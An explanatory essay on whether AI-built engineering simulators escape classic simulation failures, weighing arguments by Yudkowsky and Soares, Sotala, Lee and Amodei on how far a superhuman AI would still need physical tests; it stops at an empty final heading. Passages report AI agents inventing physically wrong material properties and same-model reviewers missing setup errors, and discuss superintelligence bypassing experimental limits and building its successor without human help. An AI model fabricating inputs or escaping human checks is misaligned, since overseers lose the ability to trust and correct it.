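# Whether AI-built simulators would escape the failure modes of engineering models

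## How simulations fail, and what an AI-built simulator is

An engineering simulation is a computer calculation of how a physical object or process will behave, such as how far a wing bends under load or how a car body folds in a crash. Engineers rely on simulations because tests on real objects take time and money, and because no one would run some tests, such as setting fire to an office tower to see how the fire spreads. Some simulations have failed because they left out physics that mattered, and others because engineers used them in conditions that no test had covered. Sometimes the people and programs that checked a simulation had the same gaps as those that produced it.

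AI systems have begun to do this work, and they may come to do it better than any human engineer. Could such a designer avoid the old failures by reasoning and computation alone, or would it still have to build things and measure them? The answer matters for how fast AI capability could grow. Physical tests would limit the pace, however intelligent the designer is, if it had to wait for them at every step, but the limit would be weak if its simulations could replace most of them.

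### A loaded beam

*What is V&V?* (Schwer, 2009) presents an example small enough to follow from start to finish, devised by a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). A hollow, tapered beam two metres long sticks out from a wall and carries a load. The problem is to find how far the free end drops.

The simulation begins with assumptions. The metal is uniform and springs back fully when the load comes off. The beam bends only a little, and only in one plane. Under these simplifications a standard theory of bending gives one governing equation:

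d²/dx² [ E · I(x) · d²w/dx² ] = q(x)

Here w is the deflection at distance x from the wall, q is the load per unit length, and E is the modulus of elasticity, which measures how strongly the metal resists stretching. I(x) measures how much the shape of the cross-section resists bending at each point along the taper. The equation also needs conditions at the ends. At the wall the beam cannot move up or down, but it can turn slightly, by an angle equal to the bending moment there times f, the flexibility of the support. A perfectly rigid clamp has f = 0.

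The theory does not supply E or f, so somebody has to measure them. The example requires ten measurements of E and twenty of f, which give f = 8.404 × 10⁻⁷ radians per newton-metre.

A computer cannot handle the beam's infinitely many points, so the program divides the beam into short pieces, called elements, which form a mesh. The program lets the beam bend only in a simple pattern within each element, which turns the differential equation into a finite set of ordinary simultaneous equations. The part of the program that solves these equations is called the solver. A whole program of this kind, which computes a physical system step by step from stated equations, is called a conventional solver. Programs for airflow, heat or the stresses in an engine block work on the same principle, but their equations are usually partial differential equations (PDEs), which describe change in several directions,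 or in space and time, at once.

With a rigid clamp and four elements, the computed drop at the tip is 13.10 mm. Eight elements give 13.01 mm, twelve give 12.99 mm and two hundred give 12.98 mm, so the answer has converged. Using the measured flexibility of the support raises it to 14.24 mm. The beam turns at the wall by less than a twentieth of a degree, but over two metres that adds 1.26 mm, about ten times the change from refining the mesh. Ten tested beams dropped 15.36 mm on average. Schwer calls the example illustrative, so these figures show how the method works but are weak evidence of how accurate beam theory is in general.

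### Verification and validation

Engineers check such a calculation in two ways. In verification, they check whether the program solves its equations correctly. In validation, they compare its results with physical tests to judge whether the equations describe the real system well enough for the intended use.

Verification of the beam program has two parts. The first checks the code. Schwer ran it on an easier beam, evenly loaded and without the spring at the wall, for which an exact solution is known. The error should shrink with the square of the element length, and it did. For harder equations with no known exact solution, programmers can choose a solution, calculate the load that would produce it, and see whether the code recovers the solution from that load. The second part checks the particular calculation. Schwer compared the answers from three meshes and estimated that the coarseness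 of the mesh contributed an error of about 0.13%.

This verification would have succeeded even with the wrong support. If the engineer had assumed a rigid clamp, the exact solution used for comparison would have assumed one too, so the missing flexibility would not have caused any disagreement between them. Refining the mesh brings the program closer to the exact solution of the equation it has, and an infinitely fast computer would return 12.98 mm. Here, refinement moves the answer slightly further from the test results, because the coarse mesh's error happened to bring it closer to them. Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003) warn in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* that errors can cancel and make a simulation look validated. They therefore put verification first, while insisting that verification "does not address whether the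 conceptual model has any relationship to the real world".

*What is Verification and Validation?*, a leaflet that ASME issued with NAFEMS, an international association for engineering analysis, also states that only physical observation can settle whether a model contains enough physics. Its example is a rigid clamp, which is easy to describe mathematically but does not exist in laboratories.

Validation has its own weakness, because whether a model predicts "well enough" depends on the test chosen. Schwer required the prediction to fall within 10% of the measurement. The error was 1.4% against a single test beam, which deflected 14.44 mm, and 7.3% against the mean of ten beams. The model passed both times, but Schwer attributed this to luck, since a single computed number happened to fall close enough to scattered measurements. *V&V Example Problem* (Paez, Simons and colleagues, 2007),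 an early version of the same example, gives a clearer example of the weakness. Its model passed a 10% test and a test that allowed three standard deviations of the measurements, then failed a stricter test at all four measuring points. The stricter test compared the spread of predicted deflections with the spread of measured ones.

### Four kinds of failure

The first is unmodeled physics, where the equations omit an effect that matters in the real system. Modeling the clamp as rigid, for example, leaves the prediction 15% short. *On the Application of the Area Metric to Validation Exercises* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2022) analyzes the ASME beam with the spring included and treats the numerical and measurement errors as negligible. The mean of the simulations still differs from the mean of the tests by 8.4% of the measured value. The paper attributes such a difference to the assumptions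 in the mathematical model. The figure gives the size of the error but does not identify the assumption at fault.

Extrapolation is the use of a simulator outside its tested range, the conditions in which someone has checked it. For the beam, doubling the load always doubles the computed drop, because the equation doesn't account for metal yielding. A large enough load bends a real beam permanently. Brake (2014), in *A method for the quantification of model form error*, complained that modelers often declare a model valid once it matches the data, with little thought for what happens at, for instance, a higher load. Two models that fit the same data equally well can give different results when the load rises, and Brake added that engineers have few means of choosing between such models.

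How serious this is depends on how far the range of use is from the tested range. Oberkampf and colleagues think that in most modern engineering the tests cover the whole range of use. They cite crash predictions for new car structures and the entry of a probe into another planet's atmosphere as cases of partial overlap, and they believe that for many high-consequence systems there is no overlap at all. We can say how far apart two loads or speeds are, but there is no agreed measure of how near one complicated process is to another. Oberkampf and colleagues say that an inference from tests to untested cases may be very strong where the physics is simple, as in smooth flow of an ordinary fluid, but is weak for burning turbulent gas or spreading cracks.

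A shared blind spot is an error that several models or checkers make because of a common source. Suppose two teams write separate beam programs, but both assume a rigid clamp and take Young's modulus from the same handbook. Their results will agree to a hundredth of a millimetre, and both will be wrong if the real clamp flexes. The agreement is good evidence that neither team made a programming error, but it doesn't test the assumption that the clamp is rigid. Physical tests can also lose their independence if modelers see the results before making their predictions, because people who know the answer tend to adjust the model until it matches. ASME and NAFEMS therefore recommend hiding the test results until the predictions are in.

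The fourth kind of failure is numerical error. Its main sources, according to Oberkampf and colleagues, are dividing space or time too coarsely, stopping an iterative calculation too early, rounding, and mistakes in the program. This kind is the easiest to fix with better computing. A finer mesh or a smaller time step reduces the errors from coarse division, though either can require too much computation for a large problem. A careful programmer, human or AI, can look for mistakes in the program.

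An engineer sees a single discrepancy and has to work out where it came from. ASME's teaching module *Introduction to VVUQ* (2026) gives an example in which a ball is launched at 50 metres per second and 45 degrees, and the model includes only gravity and air drag. The mean predicted range is 86.61 m and the mean of ten launches is 80.26 m, so the model overshoots by 6.35 m. Wind, spin or a rough surface, which the equations omit, might explain the overshoot. But the coarse time step alone contributes an uncertainty of about 2.8 m, and imperfectly known inputs, above all the drag coefficient, contribute about 5.9 m. Combined, these uncertainties come to 6.5 m, slightly more than the overshoot. The ten launches are therefore not yet enough to tell a missing force from a poor value for drag. ASME advises shortening the time step and determining the drag coefficient more precisely before looking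 at the overshoot again.

### Three meanings of "AI-built simulator"

An AI-built simulator is a simulation whose equations, code or learned weights came mainly from an AI system. The term covers three different kinds of simulator, which can fail in different ways.

The most familiar kind of AI-built simulator is a conventional solver written and run by an AI agent, a large language model that can call software tools and react to the results. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes such agents as taking the engineer's place in building the model, running the solver and reading the output. The physics still comes from stated equations, so engineers can verify the code in the usual way. But the agent chooses the assumptions, and in doing so it can repeat any human mistake. An agent trained on thousands of beam problems with rigid clamps may well assume a rigid clamp even where that is wrong. *Agentic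 Scientific Simulation* (2026) observes that much of the work on these agents has focused on translating requests into valid solver input and fixing syntax or configuration errors, which does not ensure that the agent chooses the right physics.

Agents also add mistakes of their own. *PDE-Agents* (2026) reports a trial with three invented materials that could not have been in any language model's training data. Without a database to consult, the system made up material properties that were physically wrong. A solver will accept a wrong stiffness value. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) lists ways that agents fail, including setup errors that nobody notices because the simulation runs to completion. If the same language model then reviews the result, it may miss the same errors.

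A learned simulator is a neural network trained on examples to predict what a physical system, or a conventional solver, would do. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference between conventional and learned simulators as one between deduction and induction. A conventional solver starts from conservation laws, whereas a learned simulator usually starts from pairs of inputs and outputs and adjusts its weights until it reproduces the outputs. Some learn from the equations as well, or instead. Physics-informed neural networks, for example, learn by reducing the error in a stated PDE. Neural operators learn to map a whole starting state or material field to a solution.

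A full description of flowing ice uses the nonlinear Stokes equations, which take a lot of computation to solve, so modelers often use an approximation that takes less. For a glacier in Greenland, one research group trained a network on results from such an approximation to predict the speed of the ice from its thickness and its friction with the ground. Such a network can at best match the approximation, so any physics missing from the approximation is missing from the network too. A learned simulator can also extrapolate in a second way, because it has a training range, the conditions represented in its training data, in addition to a tested range.

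Even numerical error is harder to reduce in a learned simulator. Halving the size of the beam's elements reduces the error at a known rate. Jakeman and colleagues point out that no such rate is known for most neural networks, and that the error often stops falling because training has settled on a mediocre solution. More computing power helps, but nobody can predict how much.

The remaining possibility is an AI that finds new equations or approximations, which Jakeman and colleagues call model discovery. For example, some processes, such as the finest eddies in a flow, are too small for a practical mesh to capture, but the large-scale equations still need to include their combined effect. An AI can search experimental or simulated data for a formula that describes this effect. Model discovery is the only one of the three possibilities that could in principle repair unmodeled physics, because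 it can find relationships that nobody has written down. However, it can only find relationships that show up in the data, and a formula that fits the tested range may fail beyond it. Researchers have made some progress in estimating that error for hybrids, in which a learned formula sits inside well-established equations. Jakeman and colleagues judge that reliable estimates for purely learned models still need significant research.

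### What "superhuman" means

The superhuman designer in this question reasons faster and better than any human engineer, and it can draw on everything people have recorded, including papers, handbooks, test reports and failed designs. It can work in all three ways and combine them. Its computing power is large but finite, so it cannot settle every question by calculating the behaviour of every atom, and it starts with only the measurements that people have already made.

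In the beam example, such a designer would know that no real support is rigid, because engineers have said so in print, and would put the spring into the equation without running a test. Finding the spring's stiffness would be harder. Paez and colleagues inferred it from twenty nominally identical calibration beams by subtracting the deflection computed for a rigid clamp from the measured deflection and attributing the rest to the support. The inferred stiffness still varied from beam to beam, with a standard deviation of about 17% of the mean, and it would have included any other effect missing from the model. If someone has measured similar supports, a good reasoner may be able to estimate the stiffness from those records. If not, the designer can make the beam strong enough that the uncertainty does not matter, or measure the stiffness.

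## The case that a superhuman designer would need few physical tests

Some writers on AI risk think a superhuman designer would rarely have to build something to find out how it behaves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the fullest list of reasons. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that building superhuman AI with present methods would lead to human extinction. Its online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, begins by conceding that minds that think a thousand times faster than people wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would sometimes have to wait for results. Similarly, a shopper who swaps a horse for a car gets to the store sooner but still spends an hour picking out groceries.

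They think the comparison overstates the delay. More thought can reduce the number of tests or the time each one takes, whereas a faster ride does not shorten the hour in the store.

### Trading thought for tests

Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways to do this. They give few engineering examples, but ordinary ones are easy to find.

A designer needs no new test if someone has already measured something that depends on the missing quantity. The beam in the previous section, for example, had a support that turned slightly at the wall. How fast a beam vibrates also depends on how firmly its support holds it, so a designer with old vibration records for the same kind of support could work out the support's flexibility from them, even if the records were made for another purpose.

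If there is no such record, a faster test may be enough. A bracket that carries a load once a minute takes almost two years to reach a million loadings, but a machine that loads it a hundred times a second can apply that many in under three hours. The faster test is a good guide if only the number of loadings matters, but not if the bracket also rusts.

Many rough tests can stand in for one good one. Suppose a designer tests n small welded samples instead of a full-size joint. Each test has a random error of typical size s, and all of them share a bias b, because small welds cool faster than large ones. The typical error of their average is

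√(b² + s²/n)

If s is 20% and there is no bias, testing a hundred samples reduces the error to 2%. If the bias is 10%, the error never falls below 10%, however many samples the designer tests. A good enough theory of cooling would let the designer correct for the bias, but the result would then depend on the theory.

A designer can also test several things at once and work out the effect of each afterwards. Suppose a pump seal involves seven yes-or-no choices, such as whether to coat it. Changing one feature at a time takes eight seals, one standard and seven variants, and each comparison uses only two measurements. Statistical plans that change several features together also take eight seals, but they use all eight measurements to judge every choice. Changing one feature at a time would take thirty-two seals to reach the same precision. The results are harder to interpret when features interact,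 as when a coating helps with one lubricant and does harm with another. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very fast thinker to accept this extra difficulty, because thinking would take it less time than another round of tests.

An AI might also use better apparatus. They suggest that instead of ordering many drugs from a biology lab one by one, it might order a single bacterium with the genes to make them all, or a bacterium that responds to instructions by radio. Chip makers already do something similar when they put many versions of a circuit on one silicon wafer and let a machine measure them. Developing the apparatus may itself take laboratory work.

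The remaining method is to skip the test and build something that works whichever guess is right. The tip of the beam drops 12.98 mm with a rigid support and 14.24 mm with the measured flexibility. If the designer knew only that the support was between rigid and twice as flexible as measured, the drop would be between 12.98 and 15.50 mm, and an adjusting screw with 3 mm of travel could level the tip in every case. The screw is not guaranteed to correct a drop from a cause the designer never thought of, such as metal that sags slowly over the years.

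Of these methods, only rereading old data and making a design that works whichever guess is right would remove a test altogether. The others still need physical measurements, but they yield more information from each one or yield it sooner. A designer who used them would still validate its simulator against the real world, but faster than people do.

### Relativity, GPS, space probes and the genome

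Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Astronomers first tested it on new data during the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, when they photographed stars near the sun and found that the sun bent their light as the theory predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares put the wait for this test at eight years and argue that it did not delay any real progress, because careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right. Einstein completed the theory in late 1915, so the wait was closer to three and a half years. The figure of eight years is right if counted from 1911, when he published a prediction half as large as the final one. He corrected that prediction by developing the theory further, without a measurement of the bending, which if anything supports their argument.

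The older evidence was the orbit of Mercury. Its closest point to the sun moves around slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's theory gives the extra angle per orbit as

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the sun, c the speed of light, a half the orbit's longest diameter, and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. This adds up to about 43 seconds of arc per century, which matches the discrepancy that astronomers had already found.

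Scientists gave Einstein's match with Mercury's orbit less credit because the data came before the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think that rule guards against hindsight bias and cheating, and that good reasoners could do without it. The advice from ASME and NAFEMS to hide test results from modelers is a similar precaution. Yudkowsky and Soares have a point about Mercury, because astronomers and physicists had measured every quantity in the formula for other reasons, so Einstein had nothing to adjust to fit the data.

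Engineering models usually have adjustable parameters, such as a friction coefficient or damping rate, so several models can fit the same existing data. Even an unbiased reasoner would need more data to choose between them.

*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?*, an article on the AI risk guide AISafety.info, argues more generally that becoming confident in a hypothesis often takes little more information than noticing it in the first place. If there are a million equally likely candidates, and each bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of one of them, it takes about 20 bits to bring that candidate to even odds and only 10 more to bring it to about a thousand to one. So most of the evidence for a theory may have been gathered before anyone has good reason to propose it. However, the calculation assumes that the right answer is among the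 million candidates, which is not the case when a simulation leaves out an effect that nobody has considered.

Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites are an example of building for more than one hypothesis. Relativity predicts that their clocks will run fast by about 38 millionths of a second a day compared with clocks on the ground. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the builders programmed the satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. In the usual history, however, a test satellite launched in 1977 carried a clock with a correction that engineers could switch on later, and they let it run uncorrected for about three weeks to measure its rate. On either account, the engineers could launch before everyone agreed about relativity. But if the usual history is right, they still did a physical test, in orbit.

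Space probes show what designers do when trials are expensive. Engineers can't launch a half-working probe to Saturn and fix whatever breaks, as programmers can with software, so they take great care to get it right before launch. They also give it general-purpose instruments that they can direct from Earth for new experiments. They manage with very few flights, but they still do a lot of physical testing on the ground, such as shaking the probe on a vibrating table and putting it in a vacuum chamber.

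The Human Genome Project gives even less support to the idea of doing without measurements. Yudkowsky and Soares report that it finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and that researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. The laboratories still had to read the DNA, because nobody could have worked out the sequence by reasoning. The project does show, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, that researchers can find the slow step in their work and speed it up. They expect a civilization of brilliant minds running at 10,000 times human speed to do the same with its slow experiments.

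### Known laws

Another argument for this view is that the physical laws that matter in engineering, such as those of motion, heat, electricity and the behaviour of electrons in atoms, are already in textbooks, where an AI can read them. If so, engineers mostly run experiments to avoid computation. For example, how strongly a piece of steel resists stretching follows in principle from the forces between its atoms, but it is far easier to pull on the steel than to calculate the answer. Better algorithms and more computing power would then let calculation replace measurement, if the calculation is feasible at all.

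AISafety.info more cautiously suggests, in the same answer, that simulations can often replace experiments when the result doesn't depend on fine-grained physics that is unknown or would take too much computation to model. In *What could a superintelligent AI do*, it also points out that Newton's theory of gravity had extensive support until people found conditions in which it failed. That is a reason for caution about extreme conditions, but it gives little reason for caution about bridges, which engineers have long designed using Newton's laws of motion.

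Yudkowsky has used protein folding to answer doubts about computing power. In a passage quoted by *Contra EY*, an online critique of his views, he recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve the folding problem without planet-sized supercomputers. He says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. AlphaFold 2 is good evidence that a prediction can take far less computing than a simulation of every atom would. But it learned from more than a hundred thousand protein structures that laboratories had already measured, so it is a better example of getting more out of old data than of calculating from known laws.

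### Prediction and its limits

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016; revised version later published in *Physica Scripta*), Kaj Sotala asks whether limits on prediction also limit what intelligence can do. He accepts that some limits are real. Weather forecasts, for example, are less accurate further ahead because small errors in the measured starting state grow, and thinking harder doesn't supply the missing measurements. But he sees no reason to think people are close to the limits. According to research he cites, people who imagine how events will unfold can handle about three causes and six steps, while computer models already handle thousands of variables.

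Much of Sotala's evidence comes from a contest in forecasting world events. The best participants, the "superforecasters", predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. They probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others, so Sotala infers that somewhat larger mental simulations could make predictions much more accurate.

Predicting world events is very different from predicting the stresses in a turbine blade, and other evidence in Sotala's paper suggests that feedback matters. Weather forecasters become accurate partly because they soon find out whether they were right. Sotala also describes an economist who predicted how Poland would change after it gave up socialism. Unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, probably because the government was reluctant to close unproductive plants. Sotala sensibly suggests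 adding the government's caution to the next model, but the economist learned about it by watching what happened. An engineer learns about unmodeled physics from a failed test in much the same way.

Sotala answers that feedback doesn't have to come from new experiments. Chess players improve by studying published games, guessing the next move and then looking it up, and an AI could do the same with scientific papers and other records on a vast scale. He therefore doubts that an AI's learning would "necessarily be strongly interaction-constrained". He makes an exception for physics, which would probably need novel experiments, and this exception matters for engineering. He suggests that an AI might get round this by concentrating on fields such as mathematics and software security, where it could learn most of what it needs without acting on the outside world.

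AISafety.info extends this idea to technology as a whole. If an AI developed theory much faster than people do, it could compare many routes to its goal and take the one that needs the least experimentation, even if people would have chosen another. If it wanted more computing power, it might rewrite the software on existing chips before trying to invent a new chip material. This argument is harder to answer than the one from known laws, because it doesn't depend on simulating difficult physics accurately. It is less useful to a designer with a fixed task, such as designing a jet engine to a given specification. The AI could also misjudge in advance which route will need the fewest experiments.

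### Simple laws and messy objects

An obvious objection to treating Einstein as a model for engineers is that his formula for Mercury needs only the mass of the sun and two numbers for the orbit, besides the constants of nature, and works for any planet. An engineer has to predict how a particular casting will behave, with its own pores and cracks, or a joint that somebody tightened by hand. Even the nominally identical beams in the previous section had supports of varying stiffness, and nobody could have used a better theory of bending to find the loosest one.

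People who hold this view can reply that the designer seldom needs to know the exact properties of a particular material or joint. Old test reports record how much common materials and joints vary, so the designer can leave a margin for the worst likely case and prefer designs whose behaviour is easy to predict. This seems right for beams, and human engineers already work this way.

The reply is weaker for a kind of object nobody has made before, because nobody has recorded how such objects vary or what makes them fail. For example, *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, an online essay, argues that a designer would need new experiments to build tiny self-replicating machines that are not based on living things. These experiments would study how the parts interact with one another and with their surroundings. A designer could avoid some of them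 by using only familiar parts, but then it couldn't build any machine that needs unfamiliar ones.

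## The case that physical tests would still be needed

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, doubts that simulation can replace physical tests, because a good simulator depends on what people have learned from tests. He makes this argument in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, an essay in his newsletter, Understanding AI, probably from early 2024. He was answering a reader who thought an AI could train on simulated physics, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero trained by playing against itself.

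Lee accepts that training in simulation works for simple mechanical tasks. OpenAI trained software in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, and it then worked on a real hand, with some caveats. A win at chess on a computer is a real win because the program contains all the rules, but designing a rocket that succeeds in simulation is a different problem from designing a real one, and probably an easier one.

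### How a rocket simulator misses a failure

Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the programmer has to leave things out. Lee argues that knowing what is safe to leave out requires knowing how rockets fail. Someone might order a part that can't stand extreme temperatures, forget that fuel sloshes in its tank and can push the rocket off course, or leave a step off the pre-launch checklist. A simulator could in principle catch any of these mistakes, but a programmer who understood one well enough to simulate it could probably avoid it in the real rocket. A mistake that nobody has thought of is likely to be missing from the simulator.

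This is a good description of how unmodeled physics gets past a simulation, but it overstates how much the programmer has to know. A program that computes the motion of the fuel will show sloshing even if its author has never heard of it. The effect disappears only if the author simplifies the fuel to a solid weight, and theory can show when that is unsafe. In an upright cylindrical tank of radius R, filled to depth h and accelerating at a, the liquid's main sideways sway has an angular frequency ω given by

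ω² = (1.841 a / R) · tanh(1.841 h / R)

For a tank four metres wide, filled four metres deep and accelerating at 20 metres per second squared, this gives one sway about every one and a half seconds. A steering system that makes corrections at about that rate can make the sway grow. A designer could work this out before any rocket failed. How fast the sway dies away is harder to calculate, especially with baffles in the tank, so a designer might still want to measure it.

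A designer can go through all the simplifications in this way and estimate how large an effect each one leaves out. It can also learn from other machines, since liquid sloshes in tanker trucks and ships too. Lee's other two examples need even less physics, because a careful reader of parts catalogues and old checklists could catch both. So a designer can foresee many failures it has never seen, and the main question is how complete its list can be.

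For familiar machines, old failure records give a rough estimate of how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind. Suppose an archive describes 200 failures, and 10 of them are the only examples of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance at about 10/200, or 5%. It assumes that the next machine tends to fail in the same ways as those in the archive, so it doesn't help with a machine unlike any of them.

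Physical tests don't reveal every failure mode either. If a fault destroys one rocket in a thousand, ten test launches have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. Tests are most useful for finding common failures that nobody expected.

### Waymo's simulator

Lee's main real-world example is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. When Lee wrote, Waymo's cars crashed much less often than the average human driver. But unusual traffic patterns sometimes confused them, they had trouble following directions from police officers, and they didn't carry passengers on freeways without a safety driver. Lee points out that many of these situations are hard to simulate. He argues that an accurate simulation of an officer directing traffic would have to include the officer's brain. He also credits the simulator's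 quality to Waymo's real driving data, which the company could use to check and improve it.

The company has since changed how it simulates. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a learned simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large collection of videos and generates interactive scenes. Waymo says it can simulate situations that its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado, an elephant or a flooded cul-de-sac. This partly answers Lee, because Waymo doesn't need to drive through a flood if other people have filmed one. But a simulated flood that looks realistic may still have the wrong depth or the wrong effect on a car. The announcement shows demonstrations but doesn't report any comparison of these scenes with measurements.

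On 30 April 2026, Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 cars after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, on faster roads, the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. The recall doesn't show that the simulator was wrong about floods, since Waymo may not have run that case, or may not have noticed that the driving software handled it badly.

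The freeway problems are more informative, because Waymo knew about them and tried to fix them. It began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025 but paused them in May 2026 after several cars drove into closed construction zones, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that the company updated the software, ran simulations and tests, and resumed freeway rides in Phoenix on 29 July. In November, California's motor vehicle regulator banned the cars from the state's freeways. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* says three of them had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame. Waymo halted freeway driving across the country and filed another recall.

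Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, one over closed freeway lanes and one over police directions. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) describes a collision that happened after a car had followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. If the car simply lost sight of the officer, testers could have found the problem without simulating a brain, provided they thought to put a truck between the car and the officer.

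So Lee was right about which situations would stay difficult, even though Waymo has driven far more real miles and has a much more flexible simulator. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% lower than human drivers', though it cautioned that differences in reporting make such comparisons difficult. Lee's claim that the cars hadn't reached superhuman ability now depends on whether we judge them by their average crash rate or their worst mistakes. The record is weaker evidence about engineering in general, because predicting how a beam will behave doesn't require interpreting hand signals, and Waymo's engineers don't have superhuman ability.

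### The state of a particular object

Even a simulator with complete and correct equations needs an accurate description of the object it simulates. Quantum theory determines the electrical properties of a perfect silicon crystal, although some, such as the band gap, are hard to compute accurately. But a real piece of silicon contains impurities, its atoms may not form a regular crystal, and its behaviour changes with temperature and pressure. In otherwise pure silicon at room temperature, one phosphorus atom for every billion silicon atoms raises the conductivity by a factor of thousands. Nobody can work out from the laws of physics how much phosphorus a particular piece contains.

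An object's history matters too, as with the hand-tightened joint in the previous section. Lee makes the same point about an AI planning an invasion of Taiwan. The AI would need to know how many troops Taiwan has, where they are and whether it has secret weapons. Lee says an AI can't deduce such facts "from first principles", which seems clearly right.

The designer therefore needs measurements, but they needn't be slow. A technician can measure the conductivity of a silicon wafer in seconds, and a factory can control its process so that each wafer is much like the last. The designer can also let the machine correct itself in use, as a thermostat does, so that nobody has to measure exactly how much heat a room loses. These methods work less well when inspection would destroy the part, or when a small hidden flaw matters a great deal. The designer then has to break some samples and use them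 to estimate how much the rest vary.

### Trial and error

People have sometimes built complicated machines very quickly, but the engineers who did this with new aircraft in the 1940s could draw on forty years of flying. The Wright brothers had much less to draw on, and they took about four years to get from their first experiments to powered flight in 1903. An AI that is expected to invent a wholly new kind of machine on its first attempt is better compared with the Wrights than with the engineers of the 1940s.

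The Wrights' experience also shows how a better test can save time. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had expected from published figures. They built a small wind tunnel and measured well over a hundred wing shapes, which was far quicker than building a glider for each one. Today a computer could calculate the lift of many of those shapes. The basic equations of airflow had already been published in the Wrights' time, but nobody could solve them for a wing. The Wrights' need for tests is therefore weak evidence that a designer with modern computers would need them.

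An AI would also depend on people or existing robots to do its physical work, at least at first. If a part failed, someone would have to examine it, order a replacement and perhaps ship samples to another laboratory. However, some past inventions were delayed partly because their inventors lacked money, worked on them part-time or struggled to persuade other people. An AI with willing human helpers might avoid much of that kind of delay.

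After a program crashes, programmers can usually find a line of reasoning that would have prevented it. Yet they still can't write large programs without running them and fixing what breaks, even though a program has no unknown physics. This is some reason to doubt the common argument that a good enough reasoner would have avoided most engineering failures because they look avoidable afterwards. A superhuman programmer would make fewer mistakes and could find many of the rest by running the code. But an engineer who wants to run a jet engine has to build one first, unless the simulator is already trustworthy.

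### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects physical tests to remain but thinks AI could greatly reduce the delay they cause. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The AI has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment and human assistants. He suggests five factors that would limit such a system once intelligence was no longer scarce.

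Experiments can go only as fast as physical processes allow. Cells take time to grow, and Amodei says that hardware and materials also limit the speed. Scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because they need each result to plan the next one.

Data may also be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps by speeding up construction of a bigger accelerator.

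Some systems, such as the weather, are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead, as Sotala also accepts. If an error in the starting measurements doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely gives only about ten more days of useful prediction, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

The other two factors are human constraints, such as laws that require clinical trials, and physical laws, such as the limit on how many transistors fit reliably on a chip. Human constraints can require a test even when the designer is already sure of the result.

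Amodei thinks intelligence would be "heavily bottlenecked" by these factors at first but would increasingly find ways around them. An AI might invent an experiment on cells that replaces one on live animals, or build an instrument to collect the missing data. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he expects AI to learn more from each experiment. He also suggests that better laboratory models, or even simulations, could reduce the number of rounds clinical trials need. To develop such a simulation, researchers would still have to compare it with what happens in patients, but many later drugs could then benefit.

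For biology, he guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one. These views are consistent because AI could run more projects at once without making each one faster. Suppose a design needs ten rounds of tests, each round takes a month, and each depends on the last. With enough laboratories, an AI could finish a hundred such designs in ten months, but it couldn't finish one in a week, even if it analyzed each result instantly. To do that, it would have to shorten the tests or need fewer of them.

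One reason for Amodei's optimism is that scientists often had the facts for a discovery years before they made it. They knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Better reasoners might have seen this sooner, though they would still have needed laboratory work to turn it into a reliable tool. Amodei says his estimates are guesses, and how well they carry over to engineering depends on the product. Shaking a bracket until it breaks takes less time than following patients for years, but a new chip factory can take years to build.

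Amodei's later statements emphasize speed more. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January 2026 essay, in which he writes that, if progress continues at the same rate, AI will be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years. In another passage, which Lockwood quotes on his website, Amodei says AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. These claims about how soon AI will become capable are compatible with his earlier view that physical limits would slow what such an AI could do. In 2024 he already expected AI to help build better AI, but thought the effect would be smaller than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit it.

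### Where the views part

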